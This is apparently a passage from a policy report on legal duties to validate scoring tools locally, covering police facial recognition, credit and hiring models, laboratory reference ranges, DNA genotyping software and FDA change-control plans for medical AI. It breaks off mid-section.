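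A deployer can meet such a duty without the training data. A police force can measure error rates directly by having volunteers of different backgrounds walk past the cameras. Balanced training images do not guarantee that those rates will be equal.

Goudie (2020) notes in *PSED* that the equality duty concerns how a public body makes decisions, not their outcome. A force must investigate and take the findings into account, but the duty sets no maximum gap in error rates between groups. Other parts of the Equality Act prohibit discrimination itself. Bridges also won on two privacy grounds, partly because the rules gave officers too much freedom to choose where to use the cameras and whom to put on a watchlist. The remedy was a declaration, as in Ewert, and the force did not appeal.

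### Later British tests

The National Physical Laboratory, Britain's measurement institute, later tested NEC's software for South Wales Police and London's Metropolitan Police, and published the results in 2023. It found no statistically significant difference in false alerts by ethnicity or sex at match thresholds of 0.6 or above, but more false alerts for Black people at lower thresholds. Equal treatment therefore depends on the threshold the police choose. The finding of no significant difference is also limited evidence of equal treatment, because a high threshold leaves few false alerts to compare.

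In December 2025 the Home Office, Britain's interior ministry, released the laboratory's results for a different system, which police use to search photographs in the Police National Database. At one setting, the share of searches that produced a false match was 0.04% for white people, 4.0% for Asian people and 5.5% for Black people. Bridges had established more than five years earlier that police must check for this kind of difference.

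### Speed, proof and the missing pass mark

Bridges won less than three years after the cameras first scanned him, while Ewert needed 18. Much of the difference came from the prison service's unkept promises to review its tools. When a duty to check has no deadline, an agency can delay a claim for years by announcing a study. Judges dismissed Ewert's case as premature in 2007 and again in 2008 because the service said a review was already under way. At the trial in 2015, there was no evidence that the service had ever finished it.

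The cases settled that the agency has to do the testing. Maxwell and Tomlinson (2020), in *Proving algorithmic discrimination*, describe the problem in Bridges as one of dividing the burden of testing and proof between the government and the person affected. A prisoner or passer-by has no access to other people's scores and outcomes, but the agency can collect them. If claimants had to prove bias first, an agency could protect itself by not testing for it.

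The duties begin at different points. The Canadian court relied heavily on warnings that the service had ignored for years, so an agency that has had no warning might have a defence. The British duty applies before first use and continues afterwards. The Law Gazette reports that South Wales Police breached it before and during both deployments and on an ongoing basis.

Neither court said how well a tool must perform. Judges are poorly placed to set a pass mark, and Lee and colleagues write that their profession has no agreed standard for how much cultural variation is tolerable. The agency or its researchers can therefore choose the pass mark, as under SB 36, and a prisoner who disagreed would have to go back to court.

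The Canadian duty applies only to the federal prison service, and the British one only to public authorities and others carrying out public functions. Whether a bank or an employer that buys a scoring model must test it on its own applicants depends on other laws.

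## Credit scores and hiring tests: when evidence from elsewhere is enough

American lenders and employers may start using a scoring model if evidence from other organisations' customers or workers supports it. The credit rule calls for a local test once the lender has enough loans of its own, but the hiring guidelines may never call for one if the jobs are similar enough. A serious argument for this leniency is that a small organisation's own data can be worse evidence than a large study done elsewhere.

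### Regulation B: borrow first, validate later

Regulation B implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, which bars lenders from discriminating by race, sex, age and several other traits. Most lenders follow the CFPB's *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)*, the version from the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau. Its section 1002.2(p) sets out what makes a credit scoring system "empirically derived, demonstrably and statistically sound". The same definition appears in the Federal Reserve's *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2003), and has four conditions:

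1. The data compare creditworthy and noncreditworthy people who applied within a reasonable preceding period.
2. The system's purpose is to evaluate creditworthiness in line with the legitimate business interests of the lender using it.
3. The developer used accepted statistical methods to build and validate it.
4. Somebody revalidates it periodically and adjusts it as necessary to keep it predictive.

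A lender may obtain such a system from someone else. If it can't validate the system on its own credit experience at the start, it must do so once it has "sufficient credit experience". A system that fails loses its status for that lender but can keep it at another lender where it passes.

The rule does not define "sufficient" or set a deadline or pass mark. The CFPB's official commentary suggests reviewing a system by checking the delinquency rate in each score band or by comparing recent applicants with the population used to validate the system. Only the first method compares predictions with outcomes. A lender with 2,000 completed loans and a 2% default rate has 40 defaults, so by the formula given earlier, its ratio of observed to expected defaults could be off by about a third. Forty defaults are therefore enough to detect a gross failure but not a moderate one.

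A lender may keep using a model that fails the test, with little consequence. Regulation B treats any system that doesn't meet the definition as "judgmental", so a failed model moves into that category. *Credit Scoring Systems Under Reg B*, a BankersOnline guide for bank compliance staff, explains that the definition is used only to decide whether a system may consider an applicant's age. The Federal Reserve (2010) told Congress that lenders may use age as a predictive factor in a validated system, but may not use race, sex, religion or national origin in any system. Even a validated system must treat the age of applicants who are 62 or over at least as favourably as that of any younger group. A lender whose model ignores age therefore loses nothing under this provision if the model fails the test or is never tested.

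The definition seems not to have changed in 2025 or 2026. The Federal Reserve's text is current to 17 July 2026, and a copy of the definitions in the legal database Lexaris in September 2026 opens with the same wording. In 2025 the CFPB proposed ending liability under Regulation B for neutral practices that disadvantage a protected group, but that proposal concerned other provisions.

### Bank supervisors ask for less than they did

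Supervisors used to expect more of banks than Regulation B requires. Under SR 11-7, the 2011 guidance on model risk, they expected banks to check a vendor's model against the bank's own outcomes and to review every model at least once a year. In April 2026 the three federal banking agencies replaced it with SR 26-2, the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026).

The new guidance still calls the validation of vendor products an important part of managing model risk. The bank's own staff or outsiders can do it. Sound practice includes understanding the model's design, development data and performance, even if the vendor keeps the code secret. It also includes comparing the model's outputs with real outcomes after adoption. Validation generally comes before first use. A bank with an urgent business need may use the model before validation, but should then consider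 limiting its use or monitoring it more closely. If performance drifts, the bank considers whether to adjust, recalibrate or redevelop the model.

The new text drops the annual review and the instruction to use the bank's own outcomes. The timing of validation now depends on the model, the available data and other practical constraints. A bank could read the new text as allowing it to rely on results from the vendor's other customers, at least for a minor model.

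A bank could also disregard SR 26-2, which contains no enforceable standards, and would face no supervisory criticism for doing so. Supervisors can still act if poor model management breaks a law or amounts to an unsafe or unsound practice. The agencies expect the guidance to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets, although it may also be relevant to a smaller bank with many complex models. That focus leaves out most of the banks that have the fewest outcomes of their own and probably depend most on vendors.

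The guidance also excludes generative AI, which produces text and other content, and agentic AI, which carries out tasks with some independence. The agencies excluded them because they consider both novel and quickly changing, and they leave each bank to choose suitable controls through its own governance. SR 26-2 therefore covers a logistic regression that screens loan applications but not a language model that does the same job. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), a companion bulletin from the regulator of national banks, announces a plan to request information on banks' use of AI, including generative and agentic AI. It also withdraws the OCC's 1997 guidance on examining credit scoring models.

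### When an employer may borrow a validity study

Title VII of the Civil Rights Act prohibits discrimination in employment. An employer can violate it unintentionally, through what lawyers call disparate impact, if a hiring test screens out one group more than another and the employer cannot show that the test is job-related and consistent with business necessity. In 1978 four federal agencies issued the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which describe how to show this.

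The Guidelines, which are meant to help employers comply with laws against discrimination, require a validity study only if a selection procedure has an adverse impact (Code of Federal Regulations, 2016). As a rule of thumb, that means one group's selection rate is below four-fifths of the highest group's. If 60% of men and 42% of women pass a test, the ratio is 0.7, so the employer needs evidence that the test is valid.

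The usual statistical evidence is a correlation between test scores and later job performance. Section 7 of the Guidelines, the Code of Federal Regulations' *Use of other validity studies*, accepts a study by another employer or a test publisher if it meets three conditions:

- The study clearly demonstrates that the test is valid, by the Guidelines' own technical standards.
- Workers in the two jobs perform substantially the same major work behaviours, as shown by an analysis of each job.
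- The study examined whether the test is fair to each race, sex and ethnic group that makes up a significant part of the borrower's labour market. If it did not, and the borrower cannot feasibly find out for itself, the borrower may use the test until somebody can.

An employer that relies on outside validity studies remains responsible for compliance, whatever the test publisher claims in its manual. It cannot rely on those studies if they contain variables likely to affect validity significantly. Under the Code of Federal Regulations, it should then run its own study or address the disparity some other way. Subject to a similar exception, a company with many branches can use one study for all of them, and employers can share a study under the Code's *Cooperative studies* provision. Under its *No assumption of validity* provision, testimonials, sales literature and a test's reputation do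 not count as evidence of validity.

The local work is mostly a job analysis, which a firm with ten clerks can do even though it could never measure a useful correlation between test scores and job performance. Unlike California's SB 36, the Guidelines specify what has to be similar and require an employer relying on an outside study to document it. Their main gap is that they address differences between applicants only through the fairness condition and the exception for "variables", even though two employers can offer the same work to quite different applicants.

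Courts have taken the job analysis seriously. In *EEOC v. Atlas Paper Box* (1989), a federal appeals court rejected an employer's argument based on studies done elsewhere because the employer's expert had never visited the office or studied its clerical jobs.

### The Guidelines are on their way out

On 9 June 2026 the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel (2026) concluded that the validation requirement is unlawful and unconstitutional. In its view, Title VII requires only that a practice be a reasonable way of serving a valid interest, and aptitude tests, diplomas and background checks are presumptively job-related. The Guidelines require far more, including 34 "essential" items of documentation for a study that correlates scores with performance. The Office argues that this burden pushes employers towards hiring by race, because they can avoid the study if their selection rates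 are equal.

If courts adopted this reading, few employers would need a validity study from anywhere, but courts have not yet had to rule on it. Crowell & Moring's *DOJ Guidance Backs Away From Disparate Impact Liability* (2026), a law firm's note to clients, points out that the opinion lacks the force of law and that employers can still be liable.

In July, the federal personnel office, OPM, removed references to the Guidelines from its hiring regulations but kept the requirement that federal hiring practices be job-related and based on a sound job analysis. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces Title VII, planned to issue a final rule in November 2026 that would rescind its interpretive guidelines from January 2027. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reported in October that the rescission had gone to the White House for review. The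 EEOC does not appear to have published a final rule by early December.

If the Guidelines were rescinded, Title VII would still require employers to justify a test with a disparate impact, but they would lose the text that sets out when an outside study is good enough. The National Law Review's *The EEOC’s Regulatory Agenda* (2026) describes this as the loss of a safe harbour and calls it an open question whether courts will keep treating the Guidelines' principles as persuasive. It advises employers to keep their validation records.

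### New York City: borrow until you have data, then contribute

New York City's Local Law 144 bars employers from using an automated hiring tool unless an independent auditor has checked it for bias within the past year. The auditor calculates each group's selection rate and divides it by the rate of the group selected most often. For tools that produce scores, the auditor compares how often each group scores above the median.

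Under the city's 2023 rules, an audit can pool records from several employers that use the same tool. An employer may rely on an audit containing other employers' data only if it has never used the tool or if it gave the auditor data from its own use. If there is too little historical data for a statistically significant audit, the auditor may use test data and must explain why.

This order makes sense, since a new user has no data to contribute. But the rules set no minimum for the contribution and don't require separate results for each employer. Suppose other employers supply data on 50,000 applicants, half men and half women, and the tool selects 40% of the men and 36% of the women, a ratio of 0.90. Another employer adds 500 applicants, also half men and half women, and it selected 40% of the men and 20% of the women. Its own ratio is 0.50, but the pooled ratio is still 0.90, and the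 employer may rely on the pooled ratio.

The audit also measures only selection rates, so a tool that picked people at random would tend to score well. The law does not set a ratio that a tool must reach. In *Null Compliance*, Wright, Muenster and colleagues (2024) looked for published audits from 391 employers and found 18. Some of the other employers may have decided, rightly or wrongly, that the law did not apply to them.

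### The case against a local study everywhere

Early validity studies of hiring tests disagreed. A clerical test would predict performance at one company and apparently fail at the next. Many psychologists inferred that validity depended on unseen features of each workplace, which would mean that every employer needed its own study. Frank Schmidt and John Hunter challenged that inference in *Development of a general solution to the problem of validity generalization* (1977), arguing that much of the disagreement was sampling error.

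Suppose the true correlation between a test and job performance is 0.25 at every company, and each company tests 70 workers. The standard error of a correlation is roughly

SE = (1 − ρ²) ÷ √(n − 1) = 0.9375 ÷ √69 = 0.113

where ρ is the true correlation and n the number of workers. About 95% of the local estimates will fall between 0.03 and 0.47. One company will conclude that the test is nearly useless and another that it is excellent, although nothing differs between them. About 45% of the studies will miss the usual threshold for statistical significance, so a rule that let employers keep only "significant" tests would throw out a sound test almost half the time.

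Such a study normally had about 70 workers. Schmidt later gave an example with real data from about 1,400 postal workers, among whom the correlation was 0.22. When these workers were split at random into 21 groups of 68, the correlation ranged from 0.02 to 0.39 and was statistically significant in only eight groups.

Schmidt and Hunter's method, *validity generalisation*, averages the correlations from many studies and measures how much they vary. It then subtracts the variance expected from sampling error and from other artefacts, such as supervisors at some sites rating performance less reliably. If these account for at least 75% of the variance, Schmidt and Hunter attribute the rest to artefacts too and conclude that validity does not depend on the site. An employer filling a similar job should then rely on the average, because a local study of 70 people would mostly add noise.

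This argument is strong and applies well beyond hiring. A county with 45 defendants in a subgroup, or a clinic with ten deaths, is in the same position as the company with 70 workers.

### Replies and later corrections

The 75% rule can pass a test whose validity varies a good deal between workplaces. With 70 workers per study and an average correlation of 0.25, sampling error contributes a variance of 0.0127, which is 75% of the total if the observed correlations have a standard deviation of 0.13. The remaining quarter corresponds to a standard deviation of 0.065, so the true correlation would range from 0.12 to 0.38 across most workplaces. Schmidt and Hunter would attribute the remainder to unmeasured artefacts, such as clerical errors. They may be right, but the same numbers are also consistent with a test whose correlation is three times as high at some companies as at others.

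The averages have also come down. Employers see the performance only of people they hired, and if they hired on test scores, those people are more alike than the applicants were. That lowers the correlation, so researchers adjust it upwards:

corrected r = U × r ÷ √(1 + r² × (U² − 1))

Here U is the spread of the applicants' scores divided by the spread of the workers' scores. With r = 0.25 and U = 1.5, the corrected figure is 0.36. In many studies, however, employers had hired people by other means and tested them afterwards, so there was little narrowing of the spread to correct for. Sackett, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting meta-analytic estimates of validity in personnel selection*, argued that researchers had routinely overcorrected. They estimated the validity of general cognitive ability tests at 0.31, compared with Schmidt and Hunter's 1998 estimate of 0.51. Other researchers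 dispute how far the correction should go.

For structured interviews, in which every applicant gets the same questions, Sackett and colleagues estimated a higher average of 0.42. But the true value varied widely, falling between about 0.18 and 0.66 in 80% of settings. An employer that relied on the average could greatly overestimate or underestimate the value in its own setting.

Evidence can also go out of date. In *A contemporary look at the relationship between general cognitive ability and job performance*, Sackett, Demeke and colleagues (2024) pooled only studies from this century and found a corrected correlation of about 0.22, lower than earlier estimates. Work may have changed, or the newer studies may differ in other ways. No single employer could have detected the drop with 70 workers. Detecting it took many studies, so researchers had to keep running new ones.

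A more basic limit is that a correlation, like the AUC, does not measure calibration. That hardly matters to an employer that hires the top scorers, but a lender that sets interest rates needs to know what share of borrowers at each score will default. Even conclusive evidence that the PSA's validity generalised to San Francisco would not have given judges there the right probabilities.

It is also doubtful that findings about hiring tests carry over to models that learn from local records. A reasoning test has the same questions in every office. A model can fail elsewhere because it relies on signs of where a record came from, as the pneumonia network probably did, and a written test doesn't have this weakness. The thrombosis model's expected range in new populations is also wide mainly because places really differ, not because the samples were small.

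### Combining local and outside evidence

An employer does not have to choose between its own study and everyone else's. It can average them, giving the local result this weight:

weight on local result = τ² ÷ (τ² + SE²)

Here τ is the standard deviation of the true correlation across workplaces, after removing sampling error, and SE is the standard error of the local study. The outside average gets the remaining weight, and the method assumes that this average is precise. The local result gets more weight when validity varies more between sites (larger τ) or when the local study is larger (smaller SE).

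Suppose outside studies average 0.25 and a local study finds only 0.05.

| Standard deviation of the true correlation between sites (τ) | Combined estimate, 70 local workers | Combined estimate, 700 local workers |
|---|---|---|
| 0.03 | 0.24 | 0.17 |
| 0.10 | 0.16 | 0.07 |
| 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.06 |

With τ at 0.10, a local study of 70 workers gets 44% of the weight. The combined estimate is 0.16, with a 95% interval from about 0.02 to 0.31. The local study's interval alone would run from −0.17 to 0.27, too wide to distinguish a harmful test from an ordinary one.

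The same approach works for calibration. A hospital or lender can combine, on a log scale, its own ratio of observed to expected events with the average ratio from other sites. A small deployer therefore moves its predictions only part of the way towards its own noisy result, which reduces the damage Ebrahim found when recalibrating on 100 patients.

The combined estimate depends on τ, and estimating τ takes a good number of sites. One outside study gives no information about it. The deployer also has to resemble the sites in the pool, an assumption that Sadatsafavi and colleagues needed for London. Choosing too small a τ is the dangerous mistake. In the table's top row, a company where the test barely works would report 0.24 after testing 70 workers, a figure that almost completely hides the poor local result. A deployer that pools should therefore publish the local figure next to the combined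 one, along with the τ it used.

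## Laboratory tests and forensic software: checks before first use

A lender or employer can start using a scoring model based only on evidence gathered by others. A US clinical laboratory can rely mostly on evidence from a test's manufacturer, but it must run a small check of its own before it reports any patient's result. Forensic laboratories that buy software to interpret DNA follow a similar rule but must do more of the testing themselves.

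### What a clinical laboratory must check

The rules come from the Clinical Laboratory Improvement Amendments (CLIA), a US law of 1988. Section 493.1253 of the regulations, printed in eCFR's *Analytic Systems*, applies when a laboratory introduces a test that the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has cleared or approved. If the laboratory uses the test unmodified, it has to show that it can match the manufacturer's figures for:

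- accuracy, or how close results are to the true value
- precision, or how closely repeated measurements agree
- reportable range, the span of values the test can measure.

The laboratory must also verify that the manufacturer's *reference interval*, or normal range, is appropriate for its own patients. If the manufacturer's staff do the checks, the laboratory must still show that their results match its own performance.

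A laboratory that modifies the test, or develops its own, must establish the performance figures instead of confirming somebody else's. The list is also longer, adding the smallest amount the test can detect, whether other substances interfere with it, and anything else that matters for that test. Adapting a product therefore requires a much larger study, which gives the laboratory a reason to use the product as sold.

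The duty does not cover the simplest tests, which CLIA exempts, or test systems that the laboratory used before 24 April 2003. It also does not cover AI used on hospital wards to predict illness.

These checks mainly establish that the laboratory measures a substance correctly, but they don't establish what share of local patients with an abnormal result are ill, because that depends on how common the illness is locally.

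Once a test is in use, laboratories generally run control samples on each day of testing, and may not report patients' results until the controls meet the criteria. For many tests, they must also verify calibration (that the instrument reads known samples correctly) at least every six months and after events such as replacing a critical part. But section 493.1253 sets no date for rechecking the normal range, even if the laboratory's patients change.

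### Testing 20 healthy people

A normal range usually covers the middle 95% of healthy people, so about 5% of them fall outside it. In the customary local check, which comes from the Clinical and Laboratory Standards Institute (CLSI), the laboratory tests 20 healthy local people and accepts the range if no more than two fall outside it.

CLSI allows this only if the original range was based on at least 120 people similar to the local ones in geography or demographics. The manufacturer's data make the range precise, and the laboratory looks for signs that it does not fit the local population. But the laboratory has to judge the two populations similar before it starts, which is much of what it is trying to find out.

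If a share *p* of healthy local people truly fall outside the range, the chance of passing is:

P(pass) = (1 − p)²⁰ + 20p(1 − p)¹⁹ + 190p²(1 − p)¹⁸

The three terms are the chances that zero, one and two people fall outside the range. The table compares this check with larger checks that would accept a suitable range equally often.

| Healthy local people truly outside the range | 20 tested, up to 2 outside | 60 tested, up to 5 outside | 120 tested, up to 9 outside |
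|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 92% pass | 92% pass | 92% pass |
| 10% | 68% pass | 44% pass | 23% pass |
| 20% | 21% pass | 1% pass | Under 1% pass |

A reference range that wrongly flags 10% of healthy local people, twice the intended 5%, passes the 20-person check about two times in three. One that flags 20% still passes about one time in five. If a laboratory initially considers rates of 5% and 10% equally likely, a pass raises the probability of the 5% rate only from 50% to 58%.

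The check catches gross errors. If half of healthy local people fell outside the range, the range would pass about once in 5,000 attempts. The check is therefore a reasonable last safeguard when there is already good outside evidence, but a poor substitute for that evidence.

Laboratories often allow a second attempt. If three or four people's results fall outside the range, they test another 20 people and accept the range if no more than two of those results fall outside it. This raises the pass rates to 99%, 87% and 29%. Most suitable ranges that fail the first attempt by chance therefore pass the second, but so do many unsuitable ones.

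LaValley and Graff (2022) describe taking 20 samples for each sex or age group and replacing statistical outliers with new samples. Testing groups separately helps when their normal values differ, but it raises the chance of a false alarm. With four groups, a range that suits all of them will fail in at least one 27% of the time. Replacing outliers makes failure less likely if the discarded values were genuine.

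The check also cannot detect a range that is too wide for local people. Nobody falls outside such a range, so the check always passes, and the laboratory may then report ill patients as normal.

### Inspections and what they can show

Inspectors from the government or an approved accreditation body visit most laboratories that run nonexempt tests about every two years. A laboratory with deficiencies normally has to correct them. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services, the federal agency in charge, can also fine it, stop its Medicare payments, or suspend, limit or revoke the certificate it needs to operate. A laboratory that skips its checks can therefore lose the right to test patients, while a California county that ignores SB 36 faces no comparable penalty.

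The agency publishes a yearly register, which includes laboratories that have lost their accreditation and the reasons (Code of Federal Regulations, 2012). Because the register covers serious cases, it cannot show how many laboratories skipped a verification or corrected the fault after an inspection.

In one survey of laboratories, only half reported testing samples from healthy people when they prepared their normal ranges for adults, and a quarter did so for children. A laboratory that didn't test may still have met its duty, because it may have good evidence from elsewhere. CLSI's professional guide also lists "subjective assessment" as a way to verify a range, so a laboratory can follow the guide without testing anybody.

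### Two validations for DNA software

Crime-scene samples often contain DNA from several people, some of it in tiny amounts. *Probabilistic genotyping* software compares such a mixture with a suspect's DNA profile and reports a likelihood ratio:

LR = probability of the measured DNA if the suspect contributed ÷ probability if an unrelated person did instead

A ratio of 1,000 means that the measurements are 1,000 times as probable if the suspect contributed as they are if the suspect did not. It does not mean that the odds of guilt are 1,000 to 1.

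The FBI's quality standards for forensic DNA testing distinguish two kinds of validation. *Developmental validation* establishes a new method's limits and the conditions under which it works. *Standards for Forensic DNA Testing Labs*, an older version of the standards, defines *internal validation* as testing within a laboratory to show that an established method performs as expected there.

The *QAS 2025 Guidance Document* (2025), from SWGDAM, a working group that advises on the standards, explains who does each type of validation under the current standards. The developer or another laboratory can do the developmental validation, if the source material is available. Each laboratory must do an internal validation before using the method on cases, with known samples and mixtures like those it expects to receive. Its technical leader reviews and approves the results.

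Under the standards, an organisation with several laboratories can share most of these studies between them. But each site has to do its own tests of precision, sensitivity and contamination, because these depend on the site's instruments, staff and rooms. A laboratory that moves to a new building has to repeat those three tests.

Laboratories also have to test software updates, though cosmetic changes need less testing. If the developer changes an algorithm or a statistical equation, the laboratory has to validate the new version and check that functions that worked before still do. SWGDAM suggests running the old and new versions on the same samples.

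The FBI's *Quality Assurance Standards for DNA Databasing Laboratories* (2025), which cover samples from identified people such as offenders, do not allow results produced outside the standards into the FBI's DNA database system. But auditors mostly check whether a laboratory did the right kinds of study. Once a validation has passed one external audit, later audits need not review it.

There is no general pass mark. The standards and guidelines offer little help in deciding what level of performance to demand, as Butler (2024) notes in *Summarized Information from Publicly Accessible Validation Studies*, a survey written for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST).

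### What the laboratories' own validations found

Butler examined 20 publicly accessible internal validation summaries. Nineteen concerned STRmix, a program from New Zealand's Institute of Environmental Science and Research (ESR), and ESR itself had carried out and written up ten of the 20. A laboratory may lack the expertise to validate the software alone, but a developer that writes the local validation as well as its own has an interest in both results, so the local validation is a less independent check.

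Many of the summaries did not state how many samples the laboratory had tested. Seven summaries covered five-person mixtures, which are among the hardest to interpret. San Diego's police laboratory used 12 such mixtures. Even if all 12 results were correct, the true error rate could still be 26%.

The validations led laboratories to set limits. Las Vegas police tested 15 five-person mixtures and decided not to use STRmix on such samples. They also treat any likelihood ratio between 0.001 and 1,000 as uninformative, while Sacramento County's laboratory set that range at 0.01 to 100. A ratio of 500 would therefore count as evidence against a suspect in Sacramento but not in Las Vegas.

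The most striking errors involved close relatives of the true contributors. In the Las Vegas study, some relatives whose DNA was not in the mixture received likelihood ratios from 1,000 to 10 trillion. In Jefferson County, Colorado, the highest ratio for a non-contributor appears to have been about a quadrillion. The summaries give too little detail to tell which features of the mixtures produced these figures.

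Relatives are a problem because the usual ratio compares the suspect with an unrelated person. Ratios for unrelated people can be checked mathematically. If the software's probabilities are right, the ratio for a given mixture averages 1 across random people in the population, so at most one person in *x* can receive a ratio of *x* or more. The Las Vegas laboratory also found a single unrelated non-contributor with a ratio of about 1,000, which is unsurprising after enough comparisons. ESR has used a set of 10,000 simulated people, which can directly check ratios up to roughly 10,000 but gives little evidence about whether a ratio in the trillions is the right size.

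### The same DNA in different laboratories

Studies that send identical material to many laboratories support the case for local checks. Butler reports that in a 2001 NIST study, the efficiency of similar DNA systems differed by a factor of ten because of the particular instruments, reagents and analysts involved. Results from one laboratory did not adequately predict how a nominally identical system would perform elsewhere. The equipment is now out of date, but site-specific tests are meant to detect this kind of difference.

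Interpretation varies too. In 2014 and 2015, more than 180 examiners at 55 laboratories interpreted six mixtures, and their results differed significantly between and within laboratories. Most did not yet have genotyping software. In a 2016 exercise led by the Netherlands Forensic Institute, 26 reporting officers at three laboratories assessed ten sets of profiles. All 26 reached the same conclusion on only two sets, although their comparisons produced no false inclusions. Britain's Forensic Science Regulator found a "pressing need" for consistency among eight laboratories in 2014, and a follow-up in 2018 showed improvement.

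Software has not removed the variation. In four recent proficiency tests of laboratories that use it, the ratios reported for the same sample typically spanned more than 20 orders of magnitude. Part of the spread came from laboratories comparing different hypotheses rather than from software error.

In a 2024 test with a four-person mixture, participants made no false inclusions but excluded a true contributor seven times. Many of these errors came from analysts who had assumed three contributors. Validating the software with the correct number entered would not reveal that problem, so a local test also has to include the analyst's decisions.

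### The dispute over public data

In *DNA Mixture Interpretation*, Butler, Iyer and colleagues (2024) used public data to try to assess how reliable these methods are, but concluded that public validation data lack the detail an outsider would need. Several laboratories pointed out that auditors had already reviewed their validations, and invited NIST to inspect them privately. NIST declined because the public would then have to trust NIST instead of the laboratories.

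Laboratories object to publishing validation data because the data contain the DNA profiles of people who did not consent to publication. They add that defendants can seek validation records through the courts, and that publication would be a new requirement. ESR (2021) responded to the draft review by releasing summary data from several studies, including one that pooled laboratories' internal validations. Some of the files left out the true contributors' profiles for privacy reasons, and Butler writes that the data have limited value without them.

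Privacy is a good reason to withhold profiles, but it does not explain why a summary omits the number of samples or the error counts. Even with more openness, nobody could mark an individual likelihood ratio right or wrong, because, as Butler and colleagues note, no true ratio exists for a sample. They also argue that a good average across many samples is the wrong evidence for a particular case. An assessor needs results from known mixtures of similar complexity to the case sample, but current proficiency tests consist mainly of single-person samples and simple two-person mixtures.

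### England and Wales: a code with legal force

England and Wales have a statutory Forensic Science Regulator, and the Forensic Science Regulator Act 2021 requires a code of practice. The regulator's *Forensic science activities* (2025) is the second version of that code. It replaced the first on 2 October 2025 (UKAS, *Technical Bulletin*, 2025). UKAS, the national accreditation body, assesses whether forensic units comply with the code.

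Under the code, validation starts from what the user needs. Kotecha (2023), in *Forensic Science Regulator Statutory Code of Practice (‘the Code’) Validation Gap Analysis*, lists user requirements, acceptance criteria and the method's limitations among the subjects that the first version clarified. Validation also typically requires proficiency tests or comparisons between laboratories, according to a newsletter from the Forensic Science Regulator. These can show whether a laboratory's results differ from other laboratories' results, which internal validation alone cannot do.

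The Forensic Science Regulator has been able to issue compliance notices since October 2023, according to the regulator's *Annual Report 25 July 2024*. Breaking the code does not automatically keep evidence out of court. The standard wording for expert reports includes a declaration of non-compliance, in which the expert describes the breach and the steps taken to reduce the risk.

The second version also drops some local checks. The UK government (2025) expects to save at least £350,000 a year by ending local batch testing of DNA-grade consumables, the products used to collect, store and analyse samples. The second version also replaces separate assessments of crime-scene work at 149 sites with one approach for each police organisation. Central testing makes sense for a uniform factory product, but assessing crime-scene work centrally is riskier because staff and premises differ, and an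 organisation-wide assessment could miss one poor site.

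## FDA rules on medical software that changes after clearance

The Food and Drug Administration's (FDA's) rules on software that predicts which patients will deteriorate apply mainly to the company that makes it. Since the end of 2022, that company has been able to agree on future changes with FDA in advance, including changes for a single hospital. FDA does not require a hospital that buys the software to check it on site before using it, whereas a US laboratory must check a purchased blood test on site before reporting a patient's result.

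### What FDA reviews

Software is generally a medical device if its maker intends it to diagnose, treat or prevent disease, unless an exemption applies. The developer, which FDA calls the manufacturer, must usually support its claims about what the device does and for which patients. There are three main routes to market:

- *510(k) clearance*, for a device substantially equivalent to one already on the market
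- *De Novo classification*, for a new type of device with low or moderate risk
- *premarket approval*, for the riskiest devices.

FDA authorised 168 devices with machine learning in 2024, 159 of them through 510(k) and nine through De Novo, according to *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* (2025).

FDA recommends that manufacturers test a device on representative patients, generally from several sites that did not supply the training data. These tests provide useful evidence about hospitals in general, but a good average result can hide large errors at the next site, as it did for the thrombosis model described earlier. FDA does not generally decide whether a particular hospital should use the device, or ask the hospital to show that it works there.

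A manufacturer normally needs a new 510(k) for a change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness, or for a major change in intended use. In 2024 the median 510(k) review took 151 days. A manufacturer that wanted to adjust its model separately for each hospital could therefore wait about five months for each adjustment.

### Agreeing changes in advance

Section 515C of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act lets FDA authorise a *predetermined change control plan* together with a device. The manufacturer can then make the changes in the plan without a new submission, as long as the device keeps its intended use. FDA can require the plan to include performance requirements, labelling, and notification if the device does not work as intended.

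FDA staff explained in a webinar, *Final Guidance* (2025), that predetermined change control plans are optional. The agency's advice on writing one for AI is in *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024), which it finalised that December and reissued in August 2025. Brown and Szewczyk (2025) summarise the reissued guidance for manufacturers in *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*. The guidance is not binding, but a manufacturer that uses an authorised plan has to follow that plan.

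A plan should have three parts. The *description of modifications* lists a limited number of specific changes. It states how often the manufacturer expects to make them, whether software will make them automatically, and whether every customer will get the same version.

The *modification protocol* describes how the manufacturer will collect data, retrain the model, test each change and release it. It sets the acceptance criteria in advance and keeps test data separate from training data. FDA also recommends comparing each new version with both the original device and the version before it. Comparing it only with the version before it could let small losses in performance build up over several updates.

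The *impact assessment* covers the benefits and risks of each change and of all the changes together.

FDA uses hypothetical devices to show where a plan's protection ends:

| Device | Change the plan covers | Change that needs a new submission |
|---|---|---|
| Monitor that detects when a patient becomes unstable | Retraining that cuts false alarms and keeps sensitivity within an agreed margin | A claim that it predicts instability before it begins |
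| Software that analyses skin lesions for primary care staff | Use on two more smartphones that meet the agreed camera specifications | Use with a heat-sensing camera, or by patients themselves |
| Software that finds misplaced feeding tubes on X-rays | Retraining that raises sensitivity, and use with more X-ray machines | Detecting air around the lung (pneumothorax) as well |

A manufacturer also generally needs a new submission if it makes a planned change without following the protocol. Departing from the plan would usually make the device legally "adulterated and misbranded", and FDA could respond with measures such as seizure or an injunction, which are much stronger than any sanction in California's SB 36.

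*Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* describes an update to Fibresolve, software that helps diagnose a scarring disease of the lungs. Under the update plan, the manufacturer had to show that the new version met the original targets for overall sensitivity and specificity and was not worse than the previous version in subgroups. These criteria test the device as a whole, so passing them does not establish how it performs at a particular hospital.

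### Changing a device for one site

A plan can also allow *local adaptation*, in which the manufacturer makes different changes to the device for particular sites or patients. The plan should explain which local conditions justify a change, and the labelling should describe any site-specific version.

FDA's closest example is software that recommends ventilator settings. The manufacturer initially has too little data on patients with a particular condition. Its plan allows it to retrain the model for those patients at different sites, so that recommendations for the volume of air per breath and per minute vary less. The process would run as follows:

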